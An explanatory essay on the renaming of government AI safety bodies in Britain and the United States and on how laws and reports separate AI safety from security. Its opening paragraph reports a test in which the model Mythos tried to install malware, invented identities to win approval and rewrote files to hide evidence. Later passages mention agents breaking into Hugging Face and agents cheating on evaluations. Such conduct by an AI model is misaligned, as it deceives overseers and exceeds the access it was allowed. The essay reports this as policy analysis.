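Its tests in 2026 fit the same pattern. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* describes a test of Anthropic's model Mythos that researchers stopped after about an hour. The model reportedly tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve what it was doing, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Nobody had specifically told it to do any of this. The institute said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without prompting. Its researchers often remove restrictions that a public product would have, so the test is better evidence of what the model can do than of what customers should expect.

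Losing access to models was a bigger threat to the institute's work than its new name. It tests models under voluntary agreements, and nearly all the leading developers are American. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The institute wrote that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

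Later that month the government promised the institute another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* described this as part of a plan to spend more on "artificial intelligence safety", so at least one newsroom still used the old word for the renamed institute's work.

### What the American body does

The Department of Commerce gave CAISI six duties in June 2025, none of which contains the word "safety". Some are still close to what a safety institute would do, such as making voluntary agreements with developers and testing whether their models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities.

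Other duties have little to do with safety. CAISI examines rival countries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence, and is supposed to help ensure that the United States dominates international standards. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which gives it a conflict of interest. If its testers found a serious flaw in an American model, publishing the result could give those governments a reason to regulate.

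The priorities that CAISI's chief of staff presented in March 2026 lean the same way. NIST (2026), the standards body that houses CAISI, listed five:

- spreading the use of AI through the American economy
- shaping international conditions in favour of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

The last two are security work, and the first three are industrial and foreign policy.

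CAISI's publications are harder to compare with those of its predecessor, because the public record is incomplete. Before the change, according to a NIST list, the US AI Safety Institute drafted guidelines for developers and worked with the British institute to test a model before its release. After the change, CAISI evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST also lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI has since assessed another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI now seems to specialise in assessing foreign competitors, but its research blog also covers agents that cheat on evaluations, a problem familiar to alignment researchers.

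CAISI then took on more testing without changing its name again. In May 2026 it agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had until then favoured leaving developers alone. The newspaper thinks that a decisive factor was Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, which the company considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release to the public. If that is right, one alarming model did more to bring back government testing than the removal of "safety" had done to discourage it. (The report is in Spanish and gives one of CAISI's aims as improving *la seguridad de la IA*, so readers can't tell whether the aim is safety or security.)

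The second renaming comes closest to a controlled experiment on whether a new name changes the work. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of a new era. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that agencies must use the new term in websites, reports and other documents that aren't statutes. For now, "super intelligence" means whatever "artificial intelligence" means in the U.S. Code. CAISI became CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties, with "SI" in place of "AI" and slightly shorter references to other parts of NIST. Some of the page's headings still use "CAISI".

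This change of name did not change official duties, but it may make discussion harder. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far more intelligent than people. Under the order, a spam filter that learned from labelled emails probably also counts as "super intelligence", so an American official who wants to warn about the kind of system researchers meant no longer has an obvious word for it.

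The order could eventually have legal effects as well. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a statutory definition of "super intelligence" and consider whether it should replace the existing definition of "artificial intelligence". Only Congress can adopt such a definition. If it did, a law could start or stop applying to a product that hadn't changed.

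The effect of the new name is hardest to judge for the consortium that advises NIST, because FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings or accomplishments under the old name. Although "safety" is gone from the name, one of the new task groups covers bias. Its work is quite different from checking whether a bank treats loan applicants fairly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* explains that the group will deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning, to help intelligence analysts use language models.

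### A safety report that narrowed without a new name

The *International AI Safety Report* kept its title while its contents changed. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and the 2026 edition both sort risks from general-purpose AI into three categories. *Malicious use* is deliberate misuse, and *malfunctions* are failures of the AI itself. *Systemic risks* come from the widespread use of AI across society, even if each system works as its makers intended. The sections under each category show what changed:

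| Category | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs; the global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; the environment; privacy; copyright | Jobs; human autonomy |

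The number of sections on particular risks fell from 13 to eight. All four topics under malicious use remained, while systemic risks lost five topics and gained one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge leaving out bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. The global research divide and market concentration also lost their own sections.

The report concentrates on the frontier because the evidence there is so uncertain that a careful survey is especially useful. It is reasonable to leave the broader concerns to a United Nations panel if the panel addresses them. The report still covers unemployment and ordinary unreliability, so the change doesn't amount to fully adopting the catastrophe view.

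The narrowing resembles the one the British institute announced a year earlier, when it dropped bias from its scope and changed its name. The report kept its name, so a new one can't have been necessary for this kind of change. The two cases aren't fully independent, since the British institute helps run the report's secretariat, but the experts who write the report had full discretion over its content.

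The secretariat's staff also have to work with two sets of terms. The report classes misuse, such as a terrorist asking a chatbot for help with a toxin, as a safety risk, while the institute that helps to produce the report uses "security" in its name for the same kind of risk.

### Where laws and official guidance draw the line

A ministry can use these terms loosely, but a company that has to obey a law needs to know which events the law covers. Lawmakers have defined those events in several ways.

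Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes close to the intent test. It covers high-risk systems, including software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. One paragraph requires these systems to be resilient to errors and faults, which the Act calls "robustness". The next requires "cybersecurity", meaning resistance to unauthorised outsiders who try to change how the systems work, and lists poisoned training data and deceptive inputs among the threats. A hospital's triage model must therefore cope with both a nurse who mistypes a patient's age and a criminal who alters the records.

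The EU treats safety and security together for the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to protect the model and the equipment it runs on. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do both in a single chapter called "Safety and Security". The code lists four risks that providers should consider in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

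The chapter puts safety measures and security measures in separate commitments but applies the same standard to both, which is whether the systemic risks are acceptable. For security, these are the risks from theft or unauthorised release. The chapter exempts a model from the security commitment if people can already download a more capable one. This exemption makes sense if the goal is to protect the public rather than the company's property, since a thief gains little dangerous ability by stealing the weaker model.

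California made security part of safety. Its law SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- somebody accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
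- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The first is a security failure, but it counts only if somebody gets hurt. If a foreign government copied the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer would have no critical safety incident to report until the theft led to an injury. Most security engineers would consider that far too late. Deception, however, can count before it has hurt anyone. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so under this definition it could probably qualify only as deception. Lawyers could still argue about whether the agents deceived OpenAI and what OpenAI had designed its test to provoke.

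The official English title of China's main policy document on the subject is *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but the Chinese title uses *anquan*, which covers both safety and security. A national committee on cybersecurity standards published the framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. It covers biased and unreliable outputs, as well as poisoned data, hostile inputs and stolen models. Someone who sees only the English title could expect it to cover just biased and unreliable outputs, and might conclude that China has a separate plan for AI security. "AI Safety and Security Governance Framework" would be a clumsier but more accurate title.

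NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) separates cyberattacks on AI systems from harm caused by their misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may divide its updated guidance on responding to AI incidents the same way, with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents and a possible Part B on the rest. Part B would then cover both the would-be poisoner who gets a correct answer from the hospital's chatbot and the nurse who gets a made-up dose, even though only the poisoner intends harm.

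This division could work well for the hospital, which has to shut an intruder out in one case and find the affected patients in the other. It works less well for agents, because the same incident can fall under both parts. The Hugging Face break-in would belong in Part A for Hugging Face and in Part B for OpenAI. NIST seems aware of the difficulty, since it also plans a separate document on highly capable agents that go beyond their assigned tasks during training or testing.

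### Clearer focus or political retreat?

People who defend the renamings see continuity or a sensible choice of priorities. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that when CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". In Britain, one could argue that an institute with a limited number of specialists should focus on threats that few others can test. Testing whether a model could help somebody make a weapon requires rare expertise and early access to the model, whereas checking whether a bank's software is unfair requires the bank's own data, which a financial regulator is better placed to demand.

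UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes a critic of the change, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI can benefit society. He thought the British government was turning away from safety towards national security. He had some reason to think so, because days earlier Britain and the United States had refused at a Paris summit to sign a declaration calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* takes the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to AI for defence. It warns that this could itself endanger national security, because the models have weaknesses that hackers can exploit.

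The critics are right that the British government gave something up. Its announcement names several security agencies as partners for the institute but no organisation to take over work on bias, so this was not a division of labour. Their criticism is weaker if they mean that the institute abandoned everything except crime and defence, because its work on alignment, control and deception continued or grew.

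Politics clearly influenced the American change, because Lutnick said so. Months earlier, Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, had told Axios he feared people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, as they had with social media. Lutnick's complaint about censorship suggests that this had happened in at least one government department. Even so, Sestito doubted that much was at stake for regulation, because he thought most of what governments had done until then was ineffective.

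It is hard to say how much of this the names caused. In February 2025 a minister announced the British institute's new name, new team and narrower scope on the same day, so nobody can separate their effects. The other cases suggest that changing a name has little effect on its own. CAISSI inherited CAISI's duties almost word for word, and Bengio and colleagues cut five topics from the systemic risks without changing their title.

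A name may matter more for what officials do next. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership they had founded in 2024 on the "science of AI safety". The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* calls it a partnership on AI security, although one of the partners is still called the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They will continue to compare evaluation methods and may exchange staff. But they have also agreed to develop common standards for AI security and to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Governments already have such channels for security information, and they can use them more easily for work that is called security.

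The same thing may be happening in British law. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the government intends to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with "loss-of-control" risks, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. People worried about catastrophe have wanted rules on loss of control for years, and amending a cybersecurity bill already in preparation is a quick way to get them. Depending on the details, a hospital might have to report an AI agent that escaped its limits. A cybersecurity bill would be much harder to apply to a triage model that kept sending patients of one ethnic group to the back of the queue.
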